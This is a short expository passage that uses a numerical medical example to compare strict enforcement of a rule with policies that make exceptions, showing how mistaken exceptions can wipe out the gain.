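For rules between these extremes, the choice depends on how well a policy can recognise exceptions. Suppose a rule lowers the risk of death by one percentage point for 950 of 1,000 patients and raises it by ten points for the other 50. Enforcing the rule for everybody prevents 9.5 deaths and causes 5, a net saving of 4.5 lives. A policy that departs from the rule for exactly those 50 patients saves 9.5. If it also departs by mistake for 500 of the 950 patients the rule helps, it saves only 4.5, the same as strict enforcement.
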